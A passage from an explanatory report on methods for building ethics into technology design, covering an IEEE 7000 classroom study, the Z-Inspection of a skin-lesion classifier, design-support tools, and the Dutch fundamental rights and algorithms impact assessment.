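Suppose ten people plan the teddy bear and one of them has three ideas. Eight of the ten mention ease of use, six mention safety, and only she mentions human contact. Her score is 1 − (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.5. The study's averages mean that about 70% of participants shared a typical idea from the roadmaps and about 40% shared a typical idea from the theories.

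Utilitarianism produced the most new value ideas, with an average of 9.33 per participant. Virtue ethics added 5.94 and deontology 2.50. Originality scores rose from 0.54 for utilitarianism to 0.67 for virtue ethics and 0.69 for deontology. The students also found 44 of their 47 virtues through virtue ethics. It leads to questions such as whether patients who can always reach a doctor online will become impatient, or whether doctors with a low ranking on the platform will envy their colleagues. Deontology contributed a few values that the other theories had missed, such as self-care, and was especially good at bringing out adverse effects.

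Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that teams should use the three theories together, as they had argued in a 2022 paper. Utilitarianism yields many ideas, but it can justify harming some people because others benefit. Deontology addresses this weakness because, under deontology, a good outcome does not justify an action, but it gave the students few ideas. Utilitarianism is also poorly suited to predicting how a technology will shape people's character, and virtue ethics makes up for this.

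### How much of the difference comes from the theories

The contrast between no adverse effects and ten comes largely from the instructions. In the ethics task, students had to write down harms. For the roadmap, they had to think about technology, competitors and users' needs, and nobody asked them what could go wrong. A company could add that question to its roadmap without using any moral philosophy, but the study can't show how many harms the students would then have found. It does show that people who plan in the usual way may not mention any harm unless someone asks.

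Spiekermann and Winkler claim that their method detects ten times more harm than ordinary development, citing an earlier version of this study. In the published version, the figure for harm in the roadmaps is zero, so a multiple can't be calculated.

The larger number of value ideas is also hard to attribute to the theories. All the students did the roadmap first, so they began the ethics task knowing the product better and having had six more hours of teaching. The ethics task also had three exercises, while the roadmap had one. Students averaged 5.9 new ideas per ethics exercise, only slightly more than the 5.39 they averaged with the roadmap. But the extra exercises cannot explain the whole difference, because students averaged 9.33 new ideas with utilitarianism alone, after already listing some of the obvious ones in the roadmap. Bednar and Spiekermann found statistically significant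 differences on every measure they tested, but they advise caution because they did not randomise the order of the tasks.

Counting each idea only once made the theories look less productive but more original. If the student in the example had already mentioned ease of use in her roadmap, only safety and human contact would count in the ethics task. Her score would rise from 0.5 to 1 − (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.65, although she had thought of nothing new. The same problem affects the comparison between theories. Deontology always came last, after students had already listed the common ideas, so it was bound to look less productive and more original than if it had come first. Utilitarianism came first because two small pilot studies had suggested that it prompts the most ideas, but the main study did not try any other order.

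A longer list will also tend to cover more classes of value. The fall in the share of technical values is better evidence that students thought differently, because the share does not depend on the length of the list and Bednar and Spiekermann included repeated ideas when they calculated it.

The theories helped more with the courier app than with the telemedicine system. The number of value ideas rose almost fivefold for the courier app, from 3.92 to 19.42, and about two and a half times for the telemedicine system, from 7.72 to 18.89. The telemedicine teams did better than the courier teams with the ordinary roadmap, perhaps because they could discuss it with a partner or had heard from the person running the company. They also had slightly different instructions and an online form, so the cause is uncertain.

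No couriers, patients or parents took part. Spiekermann and Winkler cite this study when they report that "each stakeholder" identified 16 to 19 values on average in three case studies, but the people who identified the values were students. A student can imagine that a courier gets exhausted, but may not know whether couriers would rank exhaustion, pay or something else first. The clothes shop example suggests that asking couriers could change the answer.

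The study also did not rate the ideas for quality, so an idea that only one student had may be brilliant or useless. Nobody built the features the students suggested or checked whether they would protect the values in question.

Environmental values were absent from the roadmaps and made up only 1.1% of the value ideas from the theories. The only one named was a greener city, because couriers ride bicycles. The students overlooked the electronic waste from smart teddy bears and the emissions from the AI functions they wanted to add. Bednar and Spiekermann do not know whether the instructions or the theories caused this. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Spiekermann and Winkler's utilitarian question lists human, social and economic values and leaves nature to "other", while the remaining two questions are about people's character and principles. The ranking criteria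 mention the environment, but they apply only to values already on the list.

In a better test, two similar teams would develop the same product, one using IEEE 7000 and the other its usual method, and the results would be compared. This would be expensive because it means paying for the product twice. Without such a trial, it's impossible to say how much the standard improves a finished product.

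### Projects outside the classroom

In a case study with a telemedicine company, Spiekermann and her colleagues found that managers were not very willing to change the company's aims to fit the ethical analysis, because they had already settled its business purpose. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend starting in the earliest phases of design. Companies can also apply the method to an existing system, but they must be prepared to invest heavily, since the analysis often calls for a different architecture.

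The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, reacted more favourably. He told Spiekermann in an interview that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would "definitely use it again". He especially liked that it directs attention to stakeholders instead of the founders' wishes. He was estimating how much the design process would change, not what young people or anyone else gained from a changed product.

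Another difficulty is that few digital products are the work of one company. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) already listed responsibility within networks of connected services among the method's main challenges. The standard requires partners that will open their systems to inspection, and many won't. The company may then have to give up a supplier it likes or build the component itself. A team that builds its product on another company's language model is likely to have this problem, since it can seldom inspect how the model was made. Investors must also accept that some of their money will go towards benefits for stakeholders.

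Training in the method has spread faster than published results. According to WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, more than 250 of the university's students have learned it since 2021. The standards body Austrian Standards certified 43 professionals as "ambassadors" in the first nine months of its programme. Under the programme's rules (Austrian Standards, 2024), the certificate covers only a person's competence, so employing a certified ambassador does not show that a company's product meets the standard.

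The City of Vienna is using the method on mein.wien, its online portal for residents. OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory, reports that the portal has 450,000 individual accounts and ten million visits a year. On 24 October 2024 the city council adopted a digital strategy that commits the administration to value-based engineering, beginning with two pilot projects for the portal. In the same month, more than 15 of the city's own experts, from fields such as data protection, health and social affairs, spent three days examining the portal's ethical aspects. They identified about 200 "value constellations", according to the city's March 2025 progress report, *Digitale Agenda Wien 2030*.

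The city's description of the workshop doesn't mention any residents taking part, although the standard calls for a wide group of stakeholders and the portal is meant for residents. City staff may know from complaints and enquiries what annoys people about the portal, but they are less likely to hear from those who have stopped using it or never opened an account.

In March 2025 the city still had to translate the 200 constellations into system requirements, which would then guide technical improvements. It had not published a ranking, so it is unclear which values it would prioritize if the budget covered only some of them. The city planned to issue its first full annual report on the strategy in early 2026, but there seems to be no public account yet of the workshop changing the portal.

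## A skin-lesion classifier: specialists from several fields examine a design together

A company that follows IEEE 7000 runs the process itself. Developers can also invite outside specialists, who receive no money from them, to examine a design using a procedure called Z-Inspection. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* that the procedure began when computer scientists tried to apply the European Union's ethics guidelines to a real AI system. They could assess the technology but knew too little about ethics or the field the system was meant for, so they recruited specialists in both.

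Zicari and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, used the procedure on exAID, an early prototype from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Neural networks can already detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in images from a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument dermatologists use to examine moles. But doctors hesitate to rely on results that come without an explanation. exAID checks for features dermatologists know, such as streaks or irregular dots, then describes them in a short text and marks them on the image.

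### How an inspection works

In the set-up phase, the organisers and developers agree on who asked for the inspection, what will happen to the results, and how to protect trade secrets. They also look for conflicts of interest. In one inspection of a product already on sale, the organisers excluded its original developers for this reason. In an overview, Z-Inspection (2024) adds that organisers should ask which stakeholders they have left out and why. Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20 people, because larger teams spend too much time coordinating.

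The exAID inspection was bigger, with 35 specialists meeting for three workshops on Zoom. They included philosophers, ethicists, policymakers, social scientists, doctors, lawyers, data protection specialists and machine learning engineers. No patient groups took part. The specialists began by agreeing on terms, since even "accuracy" could mean different things to a dermatologist and an engineer. They also asked the developers whether anyone needed the system.

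Next, the team writes scenarios that describe who will use the system, where, and what they expect from it. The exAID developers had not decided who would use it, so the team considered both dermatologists and patients who check their own moles at home. The choice affects how much people can trust an alarm. For example, a hypothetical tool might catch 90% of melanomas and wrongly flag 20% of harmless moles. If 100 of 1,000 people at a clinic have melanoma, the tool gives 90 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so one alarm in three is correct. If only 10 of 1,000 people at home have it, the tool gives 9 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so one alarm in 23 is correct.

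The team also asks for evidence of what the system can do. Vetter and colleagues noticed that developers tended to control the description of how people would use their system, even when the developers had little experience of its wider effects.

The specialists then split into small groups that work separately so that they do not influence one another. For exAID, each group had three to five members. Each group lists its concerns in its own words and looks for the value tensions behind them. People without training in ethics can consult a catalogue of common tensions, such as accuracy versus explainability or convenience versus dignity.

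To give the groups a common vocabulary, the team maps each concern to one or more of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published these in 2019 as a practical supplement to its four ethical principles. The questions in this table illustrate what each requirement could mean for exAID:

| Requirement | A question about exAID |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Will doctors stop making their own judgements if they think the tool is very accurate? |
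| Technical robustness and safety | Does it work on parts of the body that are missing from its training images? |
| Privacy and data governance | Have patients agreed to the storage of their images? |
| Transparency | Can a doctor tell a patient why the tool suggests removing a mole? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does it work on dark skin? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Will it lead to more treatment without making people healthier? |
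| Accountability | Who compensates a patient if the tool causes harm? |

Members of every group then merge the lists. This was hard in an inspection of a system that rates lung damage in COVID-19 patients, where more than 40 specialists had found over 50 issues. Different groups had described similar problems in different jargon and assigned them to different requirements. The organisers wrote a program to cluster descriptions with similar meanings, and people from the groups used the clusters to agree on a final list.

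Finally, the team bases its recommendations on the type of tension. If two values are incompatible, it advises the developers to choose between them openly and explain why. If the conflict comes from a practical limit, the developers might collect more data or test the model further. Sometimes the team finds and recommends another design that serves both values.

### One tension: finding more melanomas

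The dermatologists on the exAID team wanted help removing fewer harmless moles. They remove between 6 and 22 moles for every melanoma they find, partly because many of them fear a lawsuit if they miss one. They also wanted to find melanomas before the cancer spreads.

Two specialists in evidence-based medicine, which judges treatments by the results of rigorous studies, raised a concern the engineers had not considered. Some melanomas would never harm the patient. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis, which differs from a false alarm because the diagnosis is correct. An Australian study estimated that 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men in 2012 were overdiagnoses.

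Doctors cannot tell which melanomas will spread, so they remove most of them. A patient with a harmless one then counts as a cancer survivor. A tool that finds more harmless melanomas can improve survival rates without saving anyone, so the two specialists wanted to judge detection by its effect on deaths.

The dermatologists replied that the harm is small, since removal usually takes a minor operation without general anaesthetic. They and an AI engineer argued that preventing some cancers from spreading outweighs the unnecessary operations. The evidence-based medicine specialists answered that doctors should not screen people for melanoma until good trials show that screening reduces illness or deaths. One member of the team had co-written a review that found no such trials. A patient representative objected that only the patient, not a clinician, can judge whether a harm is small.

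The team also proposed a test of whether the tool does harm. It compares false negatives (FN, missed melanomas) and false positives (FP, harmless moles taken for melanoma) with those of current practice. The tool passes if

FN(tool) < FN(current) and FP(tool) < FP(current).

It fails if both numbers rise. If only one rises, whether it fails depends on how serious each kind of error is. The test uses microscopic examination of the removed tissue to establish which moles really were melanomas.

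This test cannot detect overdiagnosis, because harmless and dangerous melanomas are both diagnosed as melanoma under the microscope. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, and half of these melanomas would never cause harm. Without the tool, dermatologists find 30 of the 40 melanomas and also remove 400 benign moles. With it, they find 38 and remove 300 benign moles. Both kinds of error fall, so the tool passes. It passes even if the eight extra melanomas are all harmless, in which case eight more people become cancer patients and nobody lives longer. It would also pass if all eight were dangerous, in which case it may save lives.

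The evidence-based medicine specialists wanted accuracy figures to count harmful and harmless melanomas separately. That would solve the problem in principle, but nobody can yet tell the two apart before removing them. Researchers would instead have to compare deaths among people examined with and without the tool.

Overdiagnosis is almost absent from the published mapping. Zicari and colleagues give five of the seven requirements their own headings, but not technical robustness or societal well-being, where overdiagnosis would fit best. Their closest remark, under fairness, is that people might trust the tool without evidence that it helps patients. Overdiagnosis, the most important medical concern, was therefore easier to find in the specialists' own words than in the common vocabulary.

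The team told the developers that they had to address overdiagnosis before deploying exAID. It also advised them to treat the system's aim as a claim that needs evidence, and to specify whether the tool should be precise at finding any melanoma or only those that would spread.

The DFKI developers responded to the workshops by redefining the system's main aim. Zicari and colleagues do not give the new wording. They left the revised design, the prototype and its testing to later phases, so there is no evidence yet that the workshops changed the product.

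### Explaining a design to people who did not build it

The doctors could raise the issue of overdiagnosis because they understood what exAID was supposed to do. People outside engineering often don't understand a design well enough to assess it. The exAID developers could answer questions over three workshops, but many product teams have less time.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, studied how developers in industry pass early technical choices on to colleagues. They held hour-long design sessions with four AI developers, two product managers and two user interface designers. All eight thought that someone with technical expertise should draft the first plan, because others may overestimate what a model can do. But some also found it hard to explain technical choices in terms that colleagues could evaluate. All eight preferred a plan divided into stages to a plain description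 when they were shown several ways of presenting one.

The researchers then built AI LEGO, a web tool in which a developer describes a planned system in blocks, one for each of eight stages, including defining the problem, preparing data, training and collecting feedback. Colleagues open a block and see a question about it, such as whether the data could be biased or violate privacy. In the exAID case, the developer would have stated in a data block where the images came from, and a doctor could have asked whose skin was missing from them. Users can also describe a person the system might affect and have the language model GPT-4 simulate that person's concerns.

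To evaluate the tool, Wu and colleagues recruited 18 other practitioners and formed six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers drafted plans for systems based on real AI failures. The managers and designers then looked for choices that could cause harm. They used either AI LEGO, with and without the simulated people, or a Google document with an existing worksheet on harms.

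Reviewers found an average of 5.6 problems with the full tool and 1.9 with the document. Two researchers, who did not know which tool had produced each problem, rated the harms found with the full tool as somewhat more likely to occur. Severity did not differ significantly, but the researchers often disagreed in their first ratings of it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They resolved their disagreements by discussion, but such a rough measure could easily miss a real difference in severity.

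A longer list of problems does not prove that the reviewers understood the plans better. Eight of the 12 managers and designers mainly credited the simulated people, which help with imagining consequences more than with understanding technology. Because the scenarios came from real failures, the researchers could have checked whether reviewers predicted the harm that happened, but they report only the number, severity and likelihood of the problems. Team members also worked in separate sessions and never discussed the plans, and the developers did not revise the plans. The study therefore supports using such a tool to prepare for a workshop, but can't show what the tool would add to the discussion.

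*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that is meant to help designers consider harms while they are still inventing a product. The toolkit explains eight things AI can do, such as forecasting or generating content, with examples instead of technical detail. It also has 24 cards, each combining a value with questions about possible harm. Fourteen cards cover values a design should enable and ten cover values it should safeguard, a division based on Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between promoting and respecting a value.

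In a survey, 30 designers watched videos of the toolkit's first version and gave it 6.5 out of 7 for usefulness, but 5.6 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six were reluctant to leave their usual software for a separate website. Twenty-one questioned the sliders for scoring a product on each value, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers moved the toolkit to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and removed the sliders. They also added a blank grid where designers label each axis with a value and place their product ideas.

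Another 12 designers each used the new version for about 45 minutes. One was planning a study app that would suggest breaks whenever it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card, the designer realised that the feature took a decision away from students, and restructured the idea. A second designer had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood. The grid prompted this designer to ask whether residents who each see a different version of the neighbourhood still live together, and to add a feed that everyone shares.

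These examples show how a designer can turn a value tension into a different product idea, but the evidence that the cards caused the changes is weaker. Nobody worked without the toolkit for comparison, and the instructions already asked participants to design for values such as autonomy or inclusivity. Designers who came across harms in the first ten minutes averaged 3.26 major revisions, against 1.84 for the others, but they also had more time left to revise. The 3.26 figure is also puzzling, because no whole number of revisions divided among eleven or fewer people gives that average. The researchers tested the toolkit only on designers, so they don't know whether it would help engineers, lawyers or managers understand one another.

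### Can experts speak for patients?

Three of the specialists in the exAID workshops presented the patient's view. One was a journalist who wrote about public acceptance of AI and had undergone skin checks for his research. The three assumed that patients want to have dangerous melanomas found early and to avoid unnecessary treatment. That is plausible, but overdiagnosis puts these two wishes in conflict, and the team had no patients to ask which matters more.

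Surveys give reason to doubt that the experts would have guessed patients' views correctly. Zicari and colleagues cite research in which most patients supported using AI to diagnose skin cancer, and note that patients might even welcome some of the extra diagnoses that the evidence-based medicine specialists wanted to prevent. Patients' opinions also varied widely, so three representatives could hardly cover them all.

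Experts can also misjudge the professionals who will use a system. An earlier Z-Inspection examined software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software detected these signs well, but the operators who took the calls had little trust in it, which a panel that looked only at detection rates would have missed.

One argument for expert panels is that patients cannot see many of the faults that the exAID specialists found. Someone who has had a harmless melanoma removed may well believe the operation saved their life, and would have no way of finding out otherwise. Patients who tried exAID would not know that its training data contained no images of dark skin or of moles on the genitals or nails. Lawyers on the team raised the rules on consent to data use. The team also warned that in some countries, such as the United States, the tool's designers might be liable for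 errors if patients used it without a doctor.

The question of skin colour also shows why a panel needs more than one kind of expert. Melanoma is 20 to 30 times less common in Black people than in white people, and one argument in the paper is that a tool designed for light skin could be fair because light-skinned people need it so much more. The specialists in population health pointed out that melanoma is more often fatal in people of colour, because doctors diagnose it later. They wanted the developers to tackle both overdiagnosis in white patients and underdiagnosis in everyone else, but the team did not settle the matter.

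The panel's expertise justifies some of its conclusions better than others. Specialists are the right people to estimate how many extra operations a tool would cause, or to say what the law requires. But patients need to judge how bad an unnecessary operation or a cancer diagnosis is for the person who receives it, and they need the specialists' estimates to do so well. It would make sense for the panel to establish the medical and legal facts, then present them to patients before the developers fix the system's aim.

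The exAID team's patient representative recommended focus groups with real patients, and the organisers planned to involve patient groups in the next phase. Simulated people like those in AI LEGO would not be a substitute, and Wu and colleagues themselves regard them only as a starting point. Interoperable Europe, an EU site for public administrations, lists representatives of users or affected people among the members of a Z-Inspection team. Yet in 2023, Vetter and colleagues still thought that healthcare inspections would benefit from including patients' representatives, and that more experiments were needed on how to involve users.

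### Later inspections and what became of the advice

Besides the COVID-19 system, later inspections have covered software that uses satellite images to monitor the health of Dutch heathland. That inspection was part of a pilot with the Dutch government that combined Z-Inspection with an assessment of fundamental rights.

In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) report on an inspection in Seoul of a tool that shows which genes contribute most to a person's estimated risk of type 2 diabetes. Three groups examined medicine, technology, and ethics and law. The project also included a human rights assessment based on a Council of Europe method. The project leader works at the graduate school that built the tool, and organisers should consider this kind of connection during set-up.

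The medical group could not tell when in a patient's care a doctor would use the tool, or for which decision. Its members also warned that a genetic explanation can be correct and still be useless in a short consultation. Nobody had tested whether the tool helped doctors explain risks to patients, although this was one of its main purposes. Five years earlier, the exAID developers had similarly built a way to explain a prediction before establishing who needed the explanation and what for.

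Beuthan and colleagues report that the discussions strengthened the case for designing the explanations from the start, with separate versions for doctors and patients. As with exAID, this is a change in the developers' priorities, and the tool was not yet ready for clinical use.

The specialists in a Z-Inspection have no authority to make decisions. Vetter and colleagues compare them to scientists reviewing a colleague's paper. Developers can ignore the recommendations or withhold information that would make them look bad. Vetter and colleagues regard getting developers to act on the recommendations as an unsolved problem. The inspection does not certify a product, although *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests that it could help developers prepare for their legal duties.

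No published follow-up seems to show how many recommendations any developer has carried out, or whether DFKI held the focus groups. Vetter and colleagues interviewed outside stakeholders from past inspections, but they used the answers to improve the procedure. Organisers already keep a log of every inspection. A year after each one, they could ask developers to record in the log which recommendations they followed and why they rejected the rest.

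## The Dutch fundamental rights assessment: a legal test carried out as a group discussion

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) is a group discussion, like a Z-Inspection. Developers are free to ignore a Z-Inspection's recommendations, but part of the FRAIA concerns the law, and some answers mean that an organisation is not allowed to use its algorithm. Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis wrote the FRAIA at Utrecht University for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. Like other impact assessments, it documents the harm a system could do and how to prevent it, ideally before anyone uses the system. Public bodies can use it when they want to build, buy or change an algorithm, even a simple rule-based one that does not count as AI. Fundamental rights are those that a constitution or treaty guarantees, such as privacy,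 equal treatment and a fair hearing.

### Why, what and how

The English version, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), divides the discussion into four parts. Part 1 covers why the organisation wants an algorithm. The team describes the problem so that an outsider could understand it, explains why a non-digital solution would not be enough, and ranks its objectives. These should be specific enough for someone to check later whether they were met, such as saving enough work to manage with four fewer full-time staff next year. "Protection of national security" is too vague on its own. The team also lists the public values that the algorithm would serve and those that might suffer. If these conflict, the team only notes the tension at this stage.

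Two answers in Part 1 can end the project. If the algorithm is likely to affect fundamental rights, the organisation can use it only if a law allows its use clearly enough for citizens to foresee it. The organisation must also not use the algorithm if it cannot establish who is responsible for what. The team should outline an exit strategy as well, because an organisation far into a project may feel unable to turn back.

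Part 2 covers the data and the model. The team discusses whether the data is accurate, whether it represents the people the algorithm will be used on, and what biases it contains. One example is an image classifier that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, since the huskies tended to be on grass and the wolves in snow. The training set had equal numbers of husky and wolf pictures, so counting them would not have revealed the problem. A team that does not yet know what type of algorithm it wants should pause here and come back later.

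In Part 3, the team records which decisions will depend on the algorithm's output, how staff can overrule it, and whether enough of them are qualified to do so. The team also plans how to inform citizens and how often to evaluate the algorithm. An algorithm that works well in one neighbourhood may give officials misleading results in another, where the residents differ from the people in the training data.

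### The seven steps of the legal test

Part 4 is the legal test. The team goes through these steps for each fundamental right:

1. Does the algorithm affect the right?
2. Does a specific law already regulate this?
3. How serious is the interference?
4. What objectives does the algorithm serve?
5. Is it a suitable way to achieve them?
6. Is it necessary, or would a less harmful measure do?
7. Is it proportionate, meaning that the objectives are important enough to justify the interference that remains?

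Every team has to consider equal treatment, data protection and the right to good administration, because algorithms affect these most often. An annex lists many other rights that might be relevant.

The assessment of a particular right can end at step 2. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, already contains its own version of the later steps, so the team applies that law and moves on to the next right. Equal treatment law is more complicated because it has different rules for direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and the law lists all the permitted exceptions. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion, such as language, that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination in more ways, roughly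 by following steps 3 to 7.

In step 3, the team rates the interference red (serious), yellow (medium) or green (less serious), depending on how close it comes to the core of the right. For freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, a full lockdown enforced by fines would be red, a partial lockdown with fines for breaking certain rules would be yellow, and a duty to report events would be green. Advice to wear a mask would not interfere with the right at all. For a red interference, the team needs compelling reasons and must investigate much more rigorously whether the algorithm will work.

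The ministry's fictitious example is an algorithm that predicts social security fraud. The example has no figures, so the ones here are invented to show what each step contributes. Suppose a town pays benefits to 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 have a foreign background, and can investigate 500 recipients a year. If it picks people at random, it investigates 5% of each group and finds 15 cases of fraud. The town is considering an algorithm that would choose whom to investigate.

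| Method of selection | Fraud cases found | People with a foreign background investigated | Other people investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 150 of 3,000 (5%) | 350 of 7,000 (5%) |
| Algorithm | 45 | 300 of 3,000 (10%) | 200 of 7,000 (2.9%) |
| Algorithm without postcodes | 40 | 225 of 3,000 (7.5%) | 275 of 7,000 (3.9%) |

The algorithm does not use national origin, but people with a foreign background are three and a half times as likely as others to face an investigation. This may be indirect discrimination (steps 1 and 2). It can stigmatise a protected group, so the code is red (step 3). The objective is to find fraud (step 4), and the algorithm is suitable because it finds three times as many cases as random selection (step 5). But the original version is hard to defend as necessary, since the town could leave out postcodes and still find 40 of the 45 cases with much less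 unequal treatment (step 6). No fixed rule determines how much effectiveness a team should give up for a less harmful alternative, although a red code is a strong reason to choose it.

Only step 7 remains for the version without postcodes. Compared with random selection, it finds 25 more cases and investigates fewer honest people, 460 instead of 485. But people with a foreign background are still almost twice as likely as others to be investigated, and the right to equal treatment concerns how the burden is distributed, not only its total. In the ministry's example, the fictitious team decides that the benefits do not outweigh the stigma even after it has taken measures to reduce the harm, though another team could weigh the same facts differently.

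The fictitious algorithm passes the test for the right to an effective remedy because citizens can still challenge decisions. This does not make up for the discrimination, since the team tests each right separately. In this respect, the test resembles the COPD group's rule that the strictest advice prevails.

### Who takes part, and what the lawyer adds

A project leader, an expert in the field and a legal adviser attend all four parts. Others join for the questions they can help answer. Data scientists and developers, for example, join the discussion of data, and an ethics consultant helps discuss the role of humans in decisions but is not listed for Part 4.

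An ethicist could argue that investigating one group more than another is unfair. The lawyer can tell the team whether the law leaves any room for argument. If the algorithm used race itself, that would be direct discrimination, and a good reason would not justify it unless the law listed that reason as an exception. The lawyer also knows whether a statute allows the algorithm, which other requirements apply, and whether citizens will get enough information to challenge a decision in court. When the lawyer identifies a legal barrier, the organisation has to respect it even if everyone else thinks the project is worthwhile.

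Legal training helps less with choosing a colour in step 3 and with the balancing in step 7. The ministry accepts that the choice of colour has no objectively right answer and that the balancing has no hard criteria. People who have been through a fraud investigation could tell the team how serious one is, but the instrument makes their participation optional. It suggests a citizens' panel or an interest group for some questions in Parts 1 and 3. The guidance also describes citizens' help with the rights test as desirable, but the required participants for Part 4 are only the project leader, the expert in the field and the legal adviser.

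### Fifteen trials

In 2023, Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government pool of technology specialists, guided public bodies through the assessment. In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) evaluated fifteen trials, one of them still unfinished. Seven municipalities supplied eight of the cases. The organisers had wanted only municipalities, but too few applied, so the rest came from organisations such as the tax authority, the military police and the education inspectorate.

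The standard format takes five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for an introductory interview and an evaluation. Only one of the five hours is for Part 4, so a team that identifies three affected rights would have 20 minutes to take each right through all seven steps. The facilitators sometimes prepared Part 4 in advance because participants often find it complicated. They recommend leaving one or two weeks between sessions so that people can reflect and, if the discussion was heated, calm down.

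Five hours were ample in many trials but too short in others, particularly when the team still had choices to make about the algorithm. Rijks ICT Gilde and Utrecht University, which ran the trials, disagreed about what to do in such cases. Rijks ICT Gilde would have liked to look more closely at matters such as data quality, which the groups often had time to discuss only in the abstract. Utrecht University thought the public body should do that itself after the sessions.

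Between three and twenty people attended each session. Straatman and colleagues suggest four to eight, because smaller groups may be unable to answer some questions and larger ones include people with little to contribute. One participant had been told to come and did not understand why. The evaluation lists about 50 roles, including lawyers, privacy officers, data scientists, managers and staff of outside suppliers. It also lists "citizen", but does not report how many citizens came or whether the algorithm affected them. Some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add.

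Suppliers helped the others understand how an algorithm worked, but several complained about the time it took and said they would have to charge the client for it. One also described a catch-22, because early in a project too much is still unclear for the team to answer the questions properly.

Participants had other difficulties:

- They did not always know whether a technology counted as an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. All the organisations wanted a quick preliminary check, because a full assessment of every algorithm would take too long.
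- They could not tell when an answer was good enough, and they interpreted some questions differently.
- They often confused public values with fundamental rights at first.
- Most found that the questions overlapped with those of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data.

Participants who had been sceptical were always pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions about the algorithm, and said they better understood why fundamental rights and ethics matter.

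Many groups produced a first assessment of the risks, and some drew up a list of actions because they ran out of time. In a few trials, the group found no interference with a fundamental right but did find ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible. A lawyer who worked strictly through the seven steps could have missed these problems, so the facilitators had to allow room to discuss them.

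Straatman and colleagues do not report that any organisation changed or abandoned an algorithm as a result. They might not know, because Utrecht University did not normally have access to the completed forms. Large changes were also less likely because almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or were already using, although the instrument is meant for early decisions.

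The favourable impressions deserve some caution. Muis helped write the instrument, and the people who ran the trials also evaluated them. Straatman and colleagues point out that every organisation volunteered, which made positive feedback more likely and meant the trials were less likely to include very risky or controversial algorithms.

They also worry that organisations will treat the assessment as a box to tick. A negative result is a reason to revise or stop an algorithm, but a positive result does not establish that the organisation should go ahead. They therefore consider the assessment insufficient for accountability. However, Straatman said in an interview published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024) that the completed form provides "the accountability documentation". Both statements can be true if the form shows how an organisation reached its decision but not that the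 decision was lawful.

The ministry also commissioned Hooghiemstra & Partners to study how public bodies fill in the form. Utrecht University and the research firm Dialogic have developed a new version of the assessment, so some of the difficulties in the trials may no longer apply.

### Guidance ethics: starting from effects

The trials also raised ethical problems that did not affect any fundamental right. These are easier to find with a method like guidance ethics, which starts from a technology's effects instead of the law. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology, and Daniël Tijink, who works on ethics at ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, developed the method with a working group at ECP (Verbeek and Tijink, 2019, *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*). According to ECP (2020), people who wanted to use technology responsibly found lists of values and ethical frameworks helpful,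 but wanted something more active.

Participants begin by describing one specific technology in the setting where people will use it, such as AI in psychiatric care, and identifying everyone involved. Only after that do they discuss its effects, then values, and finally actions. *Handleiding* (Tijink, 2022), a manual for organisers, divides these actions into changes to technology, processes and behaviour.

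For the town's fraud algorithm, a participant might begin by describing an honest mother who gets a letter about an investigation and is afraid to open her post for weeks. The group could infer that peace of mind and trust in the town are at stake. It might then suggest leaving out postcodes (technology), telephoning people before sending a letter (process) and training investigators not to presume guilt (behaviour). The group can do all this without deciding whether the letter interferes with a fundamental right. A team using the FRAIA might suggest the same measures, but its purpose would be to make an interference acceptable.

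This approach can produce results quickly. ECP's *Workshop Begeleidingsethiek* (2021), a report on a session at the Jeroen Bosch Hospital, says the hospital could take up some of the proposed actions immediately. That is more than was reported from the FRAIA trials, but the organisers wrote this account too, and it does not show that patients benefited.

However, guidance ethics has no equivalent of step 7. Tijink describes its purpose as guiding a technology instead of judging it, and the workshop does not end in a decision on whether to go ahead. Participants could still propose abandoning the fraud algorithm, but they could also improve the letters and never notice that the selection was illegal. A public body could use both methods, starting with guidance ethics to find out what people fear and then applying the legal test to what they have described. People affected by the algorithm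 would then contribute some of the facts for the legal test, even though it does not require their participation.

### What the law requires

European law imposes more duties to assess systems than to consult the people they affect.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or their representatives, "where appropriate". It can take into account commercial interests, public interests and the security of the processing. The duty to consult has wide exceptions, and the organisation does not have to follow the views it receives. If high risks remain, the organisation must also consult the regulator, the data protection authority.

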